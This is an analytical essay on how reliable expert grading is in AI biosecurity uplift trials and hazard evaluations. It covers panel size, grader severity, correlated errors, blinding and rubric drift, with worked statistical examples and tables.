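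The same problem comes up in the June 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5, where Anthropic describes the red-teamers' scenarios as "self-graded to be largely feasible". Outside experts graded the plans of five three-person teams in the scenario trial, and every plan had critical gaps. Outside experts also graded a chemistry trial, in which seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. In a control group that small, one harsh grade could change the average a lot. Anthropic gives neither the number of graders nor an agreement figure for either trial.

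### When "no difference" is the alarming result

Anthropic says the strongest single signal in the June report came from a harmless task, devising a way to protect rice against an engineered disease. Three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage, which is worrying if the same would hold for weapons expertise.

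But unreliable graders alone can produce that result. If the graders had ranked the six plans at random, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. The less graders can tell good plans from bad ones, the more the specialists and generalists will look alike. A measure of grader agreement would have been especially useful here, but Anthropic does not give one.

Anthropic repeated the exercise for its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, with five biologists, and states that the same graders rated all the teams. This removes one problem, because a strict grader then affects every team. The specialist teams did slightly better than the generalist teams, but the graders could not reliably distinguish the two. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, conclude that generalists with the model largely overcome the gap in expertise. They may be right, but confidence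 in that conclusion would require evidence that the same graders could tell specialists' plans from generalists' when neither had the model. The exercise could not provide that evidence because every team had the model.

Unreliable grading has the opposite effect on the conclusion of an uplift trial, where "no difference" is the reassuring result. Random error spreads out the scores within each group and makes a real difference harder to detect. If the grader's consistency ICC is 0.45, a trial needs about 2.2 times as many participants as with perfect grading to have the same chance of detecting a given effect.

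The two best-known early studies date from 2024 and tested models that are now long out of date. In one, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had experts rate attack plans from teams with and without a language model, and found no statistically significant difference in viability. (Jin and colleagues cite the study as showing that models lower the barrier to planning an attack, which isn't what it found.) The models of the time may well have been of little use, but a modest number of plans and noisy ratings would also tend to give a null result.

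Gryphon Scientific helped evaluate the answers in OpenAI's early trial, which had 50 biology experts and 50 students. With GPT-4, accuracy rose by an average of 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. As a share of the scale, even the larger effect is smaller than the gap between the strictest and most lenient FUSE experts. If different graders scored the participants with and without GPT-4, differences in strictness could easily hide an effect of this size or produce a false one.

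### Estimates without a fixed scale

Anthropic's graders also estimated that the work in the June rice exercise would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. Anthropic does not say whether that range reflects differences between the teams' plans or between the graders. If it reflects differences between the graders, two experts' estimates for the same plan could differ by more than a factor of two.

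The November 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.2 includes similar estimates, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders put the time saved at 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. The June figure was 72.5, but the November exercise used different tasks, on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths, so the drop doesn't mean that the models got worse. It does show that such a number means little without details of the task and the graders. No plan in or before the November exercise scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the threshold, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what number would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, but publishing the number would solve only part of the problem, because a threshold of, say, 5 out of 10 would be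 harder to reach with a stricter panel.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encourages Anthropic to scale up its human-run tests, develop new tests with third parties, and conduct independent risk assessments.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared how much a model called Beam and a rival model, Kimi K3, helped novices. Aliases hid the models' identities from the participants, which kept the participants' expectations from affecting the results but does not establish what the graders knew. Two outside specialists helped in-house experts at the contractor, Nemesys Insights, write and weight the grading criteria. Beam's developer concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but acknowledged the small sample and a significant outlier.

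Whether the help was "material" depends on the threshold the panel sets. With so few participants, a single outlying score could reflect a grading error, an unusually able novice or real danger. The obvious check would be to have a second expert score that plan without seeing the first score.

### How experts agree when nothing is secret

Secrecy may not explain all of this disagreement, because experts also disagree in fields where they can publish everything. For HealthBench (2025), OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to write rubrics for 5,000 conversations about health. Physicians also judged whether model responses met a set of criteria that apply to many of the conversations. Two physicians gave the same verdict in roughly 55 to 75% of cases, depending on the type of criterion. If the verdicts split evenly between yes and no, chance alone would give 50%. The physicians were applying written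 criteria to fairly short responses, so there's no reason to expect vetted weapons experts to agree more often by default.

Experts seem to agree more on specific questions than on overall judgements. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. They disagreed completely in 7.7% of cases on multiple-choice questions and 19.8% on rating scales. The rating-scale disagreements were most common for a cumulative score of the evidence and for the paper's overall reliability. Many were mild, with ratings on three neighbouring levels in 15 of the 19 cases. The researchers treat a deviation of one level as good agreement, which is reasonable for a summary of the literature but less so for a scale on which one level separates a worrying model from an acceptable one.

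This fits the FUSE results, where the experts agreed least on innovation. It also suggests that each of Anthropic's 18 gates should be more reliable than its 0-to-4 uplift scale, although Anthropic hasn't published the data needed to check this.

When failures are rare, graders answering specific questions can agree on most items but still disagree about which ones fail. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark on analysing microscope images, has rubric items marked as critical, much like the gates. A cell biologist, who was one of the benchmark's authors, reviewed 20 runs without seeing the autograder's decisions. The two agreed on 97% of critical items, but kappa was only 0.52. The biologist failed 8 of 221 items, and the autograder caught four of those. The figures imply that the autograder also failed about three items the biologist had passed, so the two agreed on only four of the roughly 11 items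 that either one failed. No other person reviewed the 20 runs, so they cannot show how often a second biologist would have agreed.

Open studies don't always report agreement among experts, either. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) compares three experts with an autograder on 108 responses. It reports 80.1% exact agreement over 6,075 pairs of ratings, but each pair consists of one expert's rating and the autograder's. The experts could have agreed with one another more often than that, or much less often.

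Some benchmark papers instead report how many expert reviewers approved a task or its rubric. Approval is evidence that the task is sensible, but two reviewers who approve a task can still give the same answer very different marks.

### How thin the evidence is

The table lists what developers and researchers published about grading in the tests whose graders are best documented. The last column covers only agreement between human experts.

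| Test | Graders | Did graders know the source? | Material | Agreement figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUSE | 3 | Model names hidden | 50 conversations, 50 answers | ICC 0.91 and 0.85 |
| Virology protocols, April 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 33 protocols | None |
| Catastrophic scenarios, April 2026 | "Multiple" | Not stated | 10 plans | None |
| Team scenarios, June 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | 5 plans | None |
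| Rice exercise, September 2026 | Not stated, but the same for all teams | Not stated | 5 plans | None |

Anthropic may well have calculated agreement figures and left them out, so the gaps in the table are not evidence that its graders disagreed. They do mean that a reader has to take the quality of the grading on trust, and it is hard to see what danger a sentence with the missing numbers would pose. McCaslin and colleagues even supply sample wording for such a sentence, with an alpha of 0.81. (The number is an illustration, not a measurement, in case anyone is tempted to cite it.)

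The human agreement figures for hazardous material in the table come from three people who scored 100 responses, most of them probably much shorter than the plans in Anthropic's trials. The figures are some evidence that experts can tell clearly better answers from clearly worse ones. They are much weaker evidence for any particular score, which a developer relies on when it compares a panel's average with a fixed threshold.

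## How much can a panel of a few experts establish?

The three FUSE experts ranked the responses in much the same order but disagreed about how high the scores should be, which affects whether a score meets a threshold. Generalizability theory is the standard way to estimate how much of the variation in a panel's scores comes from the responses and how much from who graded them. According to Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, Cronbach and colleagues published the first comprehensive account of the theory in 1972.

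### Splitting the error into parts

The analysis has two stages. In a generalizability study, several graders score the same responses, and the analyst estimates how much of the variance in the scores comes from the quality of the responses, how much from the graders' severity, and how much is left over. In a decision study, the analyst uses those estimates to predict how reliable scores from a panel of another size would be, by dividing every variance that involves graders by the number of graders on that panel (Brennan, 1992, *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*).

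Suppose experts mark yeast protocols with a longer rubric worth 100 points. A study with many graders gives a variance of 100 for quality, 30 for grader severity and 70 for everything else. With one grader, the reliability of an absolute score is 100 / (100 + 30 + 70), or 0.50. With three graders, it is 100 / (100 + 10 + 23.3), or 0.75.

| Graders per protocol | Reliability, absolute scores | Reliability, comparisons | Standard error of an absolute score |
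| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 10.0 points |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 5.8 points |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 4.1 points |

The second and third graders together add 0.25 to the reliability of absolute scores, and the next three add only 0.11. Comparisons are more reliable at every panel size because each grader's severity cancels out.

There is a shortcut for anyone who knows only the reliability r of a single grader. The Spearman–Brown formula, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives for lengthening a test, works for adding graders too:

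panel reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The 30 for severity is invented, but not excessive. It makes up 15% of the total variance, whereas severity made up 27 to 33% of the variance in practitioners' ratings in *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching.

The choice of task can matter more than the choice of grader, as it does in Brennan's hypothetical essay-marking example. Two graders and three essay topics give a reliability of 0.68 for absolute scores. With a single topic, Brennan's variances imply that even an unlimited number of graders would reach only 0.54. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* reports that people's scores on real performance tests also depend heavily on which tasks they get. A hazard test with only one scenario has this weakness, which a bigger panel can't fix.

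### Why more responses don't cancel severity

Developers usually report a model's average score over many responses. Averaging shrinks the graders' leftover errors but not the effect of their severity, because the same three people mark every response with the same habits. In the yeast example, the average severity of a three-person panel has a standard error of √(30 / 3), or about 3.2 points, however many responses the panel marks.

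Adding the leftover error gives these standard errors for a model's average score:

| Responses graded | Three graders | Six graders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 50 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 500 | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |

Six graders who each mark ten responses produce 60 scores, and their average is more precise than one from three graders who produce 1,500.

A developer with a fixed number of expert hours should therefore spread them over more people. If three experts each mark all 50 responses, they produce 150 scores. Six experts who each mark 25 produce the same number, still with three scores per response, but the error of the average falls from 3.2 to 2.3 points. However, the developer has to vet and train three more experts, and comparisons between individual responses become slightly less reliable because different trios have marked them.

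Brennan (1993), in *Some Measurement Characteristics of Aggregated Versus Individual Scores*, warns against assuming that group averages are always more reliable than individual scores. In one example, students rated physics classes on eight questions. The reliability was 0.83 for individual students' ratings but only 0.65 for the averages of classes with 20 students. The averages were less reliable partly because the classes differed little from one another, which is also true of the twelve models' harm scores in FUSE. Larger classes would remove only some of the error, because every student answered the same eight questions. By Brennan's figures, even an unlimited number of students per class would raise the reliability of the averages only to about 0.83.

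In a hazard test, the shared panel plays the same role as those shared questions. A grader who dislikes one model's writing style will mark down all of that model's responses, and grading more of them won't correct the bias.

### If FUSE had hired different experts

The three FUSE experts gave average scores of 62.9, 62.1 and 51.2 on defence, for a panel average of 58.7. With an illustrative pass mark of 60, the models in the sample would fail. Without the strict expert, the average would be 62.5 and they would pass. With two experts that strict and one of the more lenient ones, the average would be about 55. The conversations are identical in all three cases, so the verdict depends on which experts were available.

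Taking the median protects a panel from one unusual member but not from two. For quality reviews in software engineering, *Three Empirical Studies on the Agreement of Reviewers* (2012) recommends using three independent reviewers and taking their median assessment. The median of the three FUSE averages is 62.1, a pass, but with a second strict expert it would drop to 51.2. The median can also discard the judgment of the one member who noticed what was wrong.

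If the three experts were a random sample from a larger pool in which severity was normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the pool's average would run from roughly 42 to 75. It is this wide partly because three people are too few to estimate well how much experts differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same difficulty in simulated scores from three AI models. The estimated variance of the models' severity was 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136, so the upper end is about 200 times the lower one.

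A small panel has almost no chance of settling a close result. Even if researchers knew that the variance of severity among experts was about 43, as the FUSE averages suggest, they would need around 70 experts to conclude with 95% confidence from an average of 58.7 that the true average was below 60. That may be more people than are qualified and cleared to do the work. If the average were ten points below the threshold, two experts would be enough. Because a small panel can settle such clear cases, a model report should say how far the score was from the threshold.

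The confidence intervals reported with such scores often leave out this uncertainty. For expert agreement on defence, Jin and colleagues report an ICC interval of 0.85 to 0.95. To calculate it, they drew 2,000 random samples of 50 conversations from the original 50, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the ICC for each. Every sample uses the same three experts, so the interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of conversations but not from the choice of experts. The intervals for the twelve models' defence scores come from resampling scenarios and extend at most 2.6 points either way, yet on the calibration sample the autograder's average was 23.8 points above the experts'.

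A better method resamples the graders as well. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) did this with 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. It simulated a comparison between two models, one slightly worse than the other, with 5,000 ratings. When the simulation kept each rater's scores together, the p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.045. When it drew raters separately for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one, the p-value was 0.019, which overstates the evidence. In a second dataset, each group of people had rated a batch of 20 comments. Taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

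Resampling graders is much less informative with a panel of three. One sample in nine would be the same expert drawn three times, and no sample could include anyone stricter than the strictest of the three.

A developer can avoid this problem by treating the panel as fixed, that is, by claiming only that these particular people gave these scores. In Kishore's simulation, this change alone raised the reliability of absolute scores from 0.90 to 0.96. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only for the narrower claim. A release decision needs the broader claim that competent experts in general would put the model below the threshold.

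Brennan lets the investigator decide who counts as a competent expert, and asks only that they state the definition clearly so that others can judge whether it suits their purposes. A model report could do this in one phrase, such as "virologists with at least five years of laboratory experience". A narrow definition can also reduce the uncertainty. If only 12 people in the world met it and three of them did the grading, the severity error in the yeast example would be a little under 3 points instead of 3.2, because the panel would be a quarter of the pool.

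### Graders who share their mistakes

All these calculations assume that graders err independently. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. If c is the average correlation between graders' errors, a common estimate is:

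effective number of graders = k / (1 + (k − 1) × c)

When the correlation c between graders is 0.5, three graders are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and six are equivalent to 1.7. Adding more graders can never raise this number above 1 / c, which is two in this case.

In the yeast example, a correlation of 0.5 between the graders' severities would raise the severity error of a three-person panel from 3.2 to 4.5 points. Six graders would reduce it to 4.2, and an unlimited number to 3.9. Three graders with uncorrelated severities would therefore have a smaller severity error than any number of graders with this correlation.

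Measurements of this correlation for vetted experts are hard to find, but AI graders give an idea of how large the effect can be. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families. People are probably less alike than language models, but two colleagues from one contractor very likely share more errors than two strangers do. Recruiting from several contractors should help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors.

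Experts from one contractor may also share that contractor's view of what makes a plan credible. Joint training narrows the gaps between graders, as intended, but if the trainer is too lenient, all the graders become too lenient.

Graders who wrote the rubric may agree because they share an understanding that it doesn't state. Suppose two biologists write the yeast rubric and decide between themselves that "warm water" is good enough for step 3. Both will then give the point for that answer, although the rubric asks for 35 to 40 °C and a grader who hadn't helped write it might well refuse. An agreement study with only these two graders would not reveal the ambiguity. They may also be slow to credit a good method that they didn't think of when they wrote the rubric.

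Shared errors don't lower agreement figures, and can raise them. If half of the severity variance in the yeast example is common to the whole panel, a study within the panel detects only the other half. The study would give a single-grader reliability of 0.54 instead of 0.50, so the panel would look slightly better than it is. A shared taste for certain responses is even harder to detect, because it appears in the statistics as quality. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into the simulated AI graders. Their combined scores passed the usual checks for agreement with human graders, and only a separate comparison with answer length exposed the problem.

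A model report could include the number of graders who worked for the same organisation, trained together or helped write the rubric, without revealing anything hazardous. At least one grader should have none of these connections and should score before talking to the others.

### When severity looks like uplift

If different graders mark the two groups, or arms, of an uplift trial, any difference in their severity becomes part of the measured uplift.

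The effect can be large. Take a useless model, 50 participants in each arm, and the variances from the yeast example. The difference in severity between two randomly chosen graders has a standard deviation of √60, or 7.7 points. A standard significance test that ignores the graders would treat any gap above about 5 points as real. It would report a significant effect in more than half of such trials, although the true effect is zero. (Half of those false results would make the model look harmful to performance, which might at least prompt someone to check the grading.)

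Adding participants makes this worse. With 500 in each arm, a gap of 1.6 points is statistically significant, and the false positive rate rises to about 84%. Using three graders per arm instead of one would reduce the standard deviation of the severity gap to 4.5 points. That is still about half the effect OpenAI found among experts in its early trial, which was 0.88 points out of 10, or 8.8 out of 100.

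Statistical analysis cannot fix this problem afterwards. Lee and Harris explain that when a study nests one factor within another, some sources of variation become impossible to separate. Here, the graders are nested within the arms. If grader A saw only plans from the group with the model and grader B saw only plans from the control group, a ten-point gap could come from uplift, a difference in the graders' severity, or both, and there would be no way to tell which from the scores.

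The solution is a crossed design, in which every grader marks work from both arms, so that differences in severity between graders don't bias the comparison. If there is too much for everyone to read, the organisers can divide it evenly. With 40 plans and four graders, each grader could receive five randomly chosen plans from each arm, and the organisers would compare the arms within each grader's pile, then average the differences. Each pile should be in random order, so that a grader who becomes stricter during the day doesn't mark most of one arm before the other.

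Crossing doesn't help if a grader is strict with one arm and lenient with the other. A grader who expects AI to be dangerous may read a vague step generously when it comes from the arm with the model. The organisers should hide from graders which arm each plan came from, as Jin and colleagues hid the names of the models.

Hiding the label may not be enough, because a plan written with a model's help can be recognisable from its headings and smooth prose. A common template for all participants would remove some of the clues. The organisers can also ask graders to guess the arm of each plan after they have scored it. If the guesses are right about half the time in a trial with equal arms, the blinding worked. If they are right 90% of the time, readers should know that. (Some correct guesses are unavoidable when the model really does make plans better.)

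None of this takes much effort, and how graders were assigned is not hazardous information. Paskov and colleagues note that published trials often omit key methodological details because of safety concerns. A trial report could state in one sentence that every grader marked both arms without knowing which was which.

For a comparison between a new trial and an older one, some of the same graders should likewise mark work from both.

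### Many graders or a few specialists

Studies in other fields give some idea of how larger panels of experts behave. Shoufan and Damiani (2017), in *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts*, asked 20 security experts to rate the confidentiality, integrity and availability needs of 45 scenarios about communication with drones. Fleiss's kappa was only 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the scenario. Agreement was higher where most experts thought tight security was necessary. Small panels were less reliable, but adding experts beyond ten did not improve reliability further.

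That last result is compatible with the formulas above because kappa measures how well individual experts agree, and adding experts doesn't change that. It does make their average rating more stable. If a kappa of 0.17 is roughly the reliability of one expert, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.67 for the average of ten experts and 0.80 for the average of twenty.

Of the 20 experts, 14 had a bias towards a particular rating, and the other six agreed with each other more closely. Shoufan and Damiani recommend testing candidates on toy problems and looking for subsets of the panel with high agreement. This is attractive for hazard tests because the toy problems can be harmless. But there are 38,760 ways to choose six people out of 20, and some of those groups will agree well by luck, so the chosen group should be tested again on new problems. Selecting for agreement may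 also select people who share the same mistakes. If the toy problems have known answers, the organisers can avoid this by choosing the graders whose ratings are correct.

Developers could reply that the graders' expertise matters more than their number. The usual theory treats graders as interchangeable, an assumption that *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking* states explicitly for its own raters. But experts on dangerous pathogens are not interchangeable with biology graduates, and three people who have done the relevant work may be more useful than thirty who have only read about it.

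Whether that is true depends on what kind of mistakes the weaker graders make. If their errors are independent and have three times the variance of a specialist's, nine of them match three specialists, and thirty do much better. But if they also all miss the same subtle but fatal flaw in a plan and score it eight points too high, adding more of them cannot bring their typical error on that plan below eight points. The standard error of the three specialists in the yeast example is 5.8 points. The reply is therefore strongest for critical failures that only a specialist would notice.

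Expertise helps much less with deciding how severely to grade. Knowing a great deal about viruses doesn't settle whether a mediocre answer deserves 10 or 15 points out of 25. The FUSE experts were all specialists, yet their averages on defence differed by up to 11.7 points.

The reply also assumes that the developer can tell who the real specialists are. *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security* cites earlier research suggesting that experience and training alone don't make someone an expert, and raises the possibility that only a small group of "super-experts" get the right answer. A doctorate and years of laboratory work are therefore weak evidence of expertise. A test in which the specialist found most of the errors deliberately planted in a set of protocols would be much better evidence, and a developer who relies on a panel of two or three should be able to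 produce it.

A long plan may involve laboratory technique, purchasing and logistics, and a virologist may be no better than a layperson at judging the last two. Splitting the rubric by speciality makes good use of each person's knowledge, but if only one grader scores each part, nobody can measure agreement. A sensible compromise is to have two specialists judge the critical failures, where their knowledge matters most, and a larger group of less specialised but equally vetted graders award the ordinary points. In the yeast experiment, almost anyone can see whether the plan includes a bottle without sugar, but it takes more knowledge to see that the water would kill the yeast.

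## How do standards drift, and how can graders be kept on one scale?

Rubric drift is a change over time in a rubric's wording, or in how graders apply it, that would give the same response a different score. Developers release new models every few months and compare each one with its predecessor or with a fixed threshold. Drift between two rounds of grading can make a new model look more dangerous than the last one when it isn't, or hide a real increase in danger.

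### Four sources of drift

Graders can grow stricter or more lenient. After forty poor yeast protocols, a grader may grade a mediocre one more generously, or may lose patience with vague steps. Expectations also change over the years. Anthropic's uplift scale starts from what a simple web search provides, and many web searches now return an answer written by AI. An expert who takes the same wording literally should therefore give lower scores now than a few years ago.

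A developer may also revise the rubric. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) used one AI judge to score the same 270 conversations with nine OpenAI models under four versions of a rubric. Three of the nine models came within half a point of the maximum under the earliest version, and five did under a later one. Under all four versions, scores fell slightly at GPT-4o, by 0.13 to 0.30 points, and rose sharply at GPT-4.1, by 2.30 to 2.51 points. Large differences between models can therefore stay about the same after a revision, while small ones may double or halve.

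The panel's membership can change when contracts end or clearances lapse. As the FUSE scores showed, replacing a strict expert with a lenient one can raise a panel's average above a pass mark even when the conversations are the same.

Newer models also write more fluently, which shifts what graders notice. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated AI answers over three rounds tended to treat dense text and long lists of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. The density also hid contradictions and factual errors. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores with an automatic check of whether the model's final result was right. After adjusting for the task and the result of that check, the average rubric score ranged from 26.8 points too low for one model to 11.6 points too high for another. Some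 of this 38-point spread may come from good or bad work that the automatic check misses, but it is large enough that writing style could also explain much of it.

### What drift does to a comparison

Suppose last year's model averaged 52 on the 100-point yeast rubric and this year's averages 60. The real improvement is 3 points if the graders have become five points more lenient in the meantime, and 13 points if they have become five points stricter.

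The simplest way to protect a comparison of two models from drift is to ignore the old scores and grade the old responses again, mixed in random order with the new ones and without labels showing which model wrote them. Any drift then cancels out of the comparison, as grader severity does in a crossed trial. The developer has to store the old responses securely and pay experts to grade them a second time.

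Regrading doesn't help with a fixed threshold, because the people who chose the threshold assumed a certain strictness. Even slight drift can move a score across it. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 results for Claude Mythos Preview, lists scores of 0.81 and 0.94 on two long-form virology tasks, against a benchmark of 0.80. Stricter grading that lowered the first score by just over 0.01 would have put it below the benchmark.

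### Evidence from examinations

Examination boards have studied drift for decades, because they employ many graders and keep all the scores. Congdon and McQueen (2000), in *The Stability of Rater Severity in Large-Scale Assessment Programs*, followed 16 graders who marked writing by 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. Two graders marked each piece, and at the end they re-marked the first day's work. Ten of the 16 were significantly stricter or more lenient on the last day than on the first.

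A grader can also drift without becoming stricter or more lenient overall. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed essay marks from the 2002 Advanced Placement examination in English literature, which American school pupils take for university credit. Some graders became significantly more or less accurate as the marking went on, and others changed how they used particular points on the scale. A grader's average mark can miss both kinds of change. For example, a grader who stops giving very high and very low marks may keep the same average but no longer distinguish the few responses that matter most in a hazard test.

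A warm-up period may not be enough to prevent drift. *The effect of differential rater function over time (DRIFT)* (2009) describes drift in a clinical skills examination, where candidates move through a series of stations. The drift remained after the researchers dropped the first two stations from the analysis.

Drift can undermine corrections for how strict each grader is. Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009), in *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, studied ratings from the clinical skills part of the US medical licensing examination. They estimated each grader's strictness at one point in time and used the estimates to adjust later scores. The adjustments could lose much of their value over months, and in some cases became counterproductive.

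Correcting June scores for each grader's January severity can make them less accurate. Let S be the variance of severity across graders, the same in both months, and let ρ be the correlation between a grader's severity in January and in June. Uncorrected June scores contain severity error with variance S. Subtracting each grader's January severity changes that variance to 2S(1 − ρ), which is larger than S whenever ρ is below 0.5. Subtracting only the fraction ρ of the January severity leaves a variance of S(1 − ρ²), which is never larger than S. But a developer would need to know ρ to do this, and three graders are too few to give a useful estimate of it.

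Over longer periods, a grader's severity seems hard to predict from one round to the next. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* covers a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual graders' severity was not stable, and past data became less useful as the panel's membership changed.

Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* found that, across three yearly rounds of school tests from 2016 to 2018, the combined effect of grader drift on a pupil's final score was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Mathematics grading was fairly stable. Graders became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Measurement Incorporated sells test scoring, so it has an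 interest in this result, but it is plausible for a large programme in which the drifts of many graders partly cancel. Drift cancels much less in a panel of three vetted experts, and few developers seem to monitor their experts as closely as an examination board monitors its graders.

### Criteria that change during the grading

People who judge AI output often have to work out what they want as they read, whereas examination graders usually get a finished rubric. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who build software on language models design checks for a model's output on a simple task, picking out well-known names from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them started by failing any output that contained something other than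 a proper noun, but after seeing what the model produced, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns.

One participant twice gave a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite thinking the output was acceptable. Doing so keeps the scale steady but records a judgement the grader no longer holds.

Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they doubt that more time would end it, because people adapted their criteria to the model's behavior. The participants had up to 40 minutes and could add to or delete from a list of criteria suggested by a language model, so they had more freedom than an expert with a detailed rubric. Vetted experts would probably change their minds less often on a line like "water at 35 to 40 °C". But a scale with one sentence per level gives experts about as much freedom as the study's participants had.

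*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) later tested specialists. It asked five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for three tasks each, first from the task alone and then after reading three AI answers. Before reading the answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria on visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards they added or refined an average of 1.4 criteria on formatting and 4.2 on ease of understanding. The teachers went from no criteria on formatting to an average of 1.8. Reading polished answers seems to have led the experts to value polish, and a rubric for hazardous protocols written in the same way could award points for layout.

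But the experts also learned things worth keeping. One dietitian added a line to exclude certain weight-loss diets after seeing an answer that recommended them. A ban on revising the rubric would lose such knowledge. A reasonable compromise is to write the technical lines first, try them on a varied set of responses, revise once and then freeze the rubric for the round. A participant in the study by Shankar and colleagues thought the software should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting. Graders can log later ideas for the next version. When that version is ready, they should score one set of responses under both versions, so that readers know how many points the revision added or removed.

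### Training graders

In frame-of-reference training, graders score sample responses and compare their scores with ones already agreed. Raczynski (2014), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, randomly assigned 66 graders to train alone or in a group, then had them mark the same 50 essays. Training alone worked as well as training in a group. This suits a secret panel, whose members may live far apart and could each train on a secure computer. Training alone also keeps one confident expert from talking the rest into a mistake, although everyone still learns any mistakes in the agreed scores.

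Training made individual graders more consistent with themselves but did not reduce differences in severity to an acceptable level, according to research reviewed in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes's chapter on language examinations for the Council of Europe. Individual feedback didn't have a large effect either. Even experienced graders fell into types, with some caring most about vocabulary and grammar and others giving more weight to correctness or fluency. Pushing too hard for agreement is also risky, because graders can agree by attending to superficial features that everyone sees in the same way.

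Clearer wording may do more than extra training. In *LH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes turning visual designs into code, experts replaced eight generic rubrics, written by a language model, with four of their own. The old levels ran from "Inadequate" to "Expert", while the new ones depended on events a grader could check in the record, such as whether one file existed before the model created others. Agreement between judges rose by 0.15 (kappa). The number, authors and wording of the rubrics all changed at once, so the wording may not explain the whole gain.

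Training graders for hazard tests requires sample responses with agreed scores, which someone has to write, store and keep out of the actual test. Harmless examples such as the yeast protocol could teach graders how to handle vague steps, but not how serious a particular technical error is in a dangerous procedure.

### Scoring the same responses again

An anchor response is a stored response that graders score again in later rounds to show whether the standard has moved. *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (Wolfe, Myford and colleagues, 2007) describes the method for an examination in which only one person marks each essay. Very experienced graders chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores beforehand. All graders received copies during the marking, so the researchers could compare people who otherwise had no essays in common. The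 researchers also recorded when each grader started and finished every packet, which helps to show when drift occurs.

In a hazard test, the developer would keep some scored responses from the first round as anchors. In the next round, it would mix them with the new responses and give graders no sign of which are old. The analyst would then subtract each anchor's old score from its new one and average the differences.

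Take 30 anchors, and suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 12 points on a 100-point rubric. That is about what the yeast example implies for a single grader, whose leftover errors have a variance of 70 in each round (√140 = 11.8). The calculation is short:

standard error = 12 / √30 = 2.2 points

smallest shift that stands out = 1.96 × 2.2 = 4.3 points

A shift beyond about 4.3 points in either direction would be unlikely if the standard had not moved. (Using the t-distribution, as is usual for small samples, raises the figure to 4.5.)

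In the earlier example, the new model averaged 60 and the old one 52. If the anchors' scores rose by 5 points on average, the graders have probably become more lenient, and the corrected improvement is 3 points. The correction is uncertain by 4.3 points either way, so the improvement could be anywhere from −1.3 to 7.3 points, before counting other errors. The developer could not confidently say that the new model is better.

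An anchor check that finds no significant shift may still have missed a real one. With 30 anchors, the check would miss a true shift of 4.3 points half the time, and it would detect a true shift of about 6 points 80% of the time. A one-point shift would matter when comparing a score of 0.81 with a benchmark of 0.80, but about 550 anchors would be needed for a measured shift of that size to be statistically significant. A model report that mentions an anchor check should therefore give the number of anchors and the interval around the shift.

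The four sources of drift call for different checks:

| Possible change | How to check it |
| --- | --- |
| Graders' strictness | The same graders re-score anchors with the old rubric |
| Rubric | The same graders score anchors under both versions |
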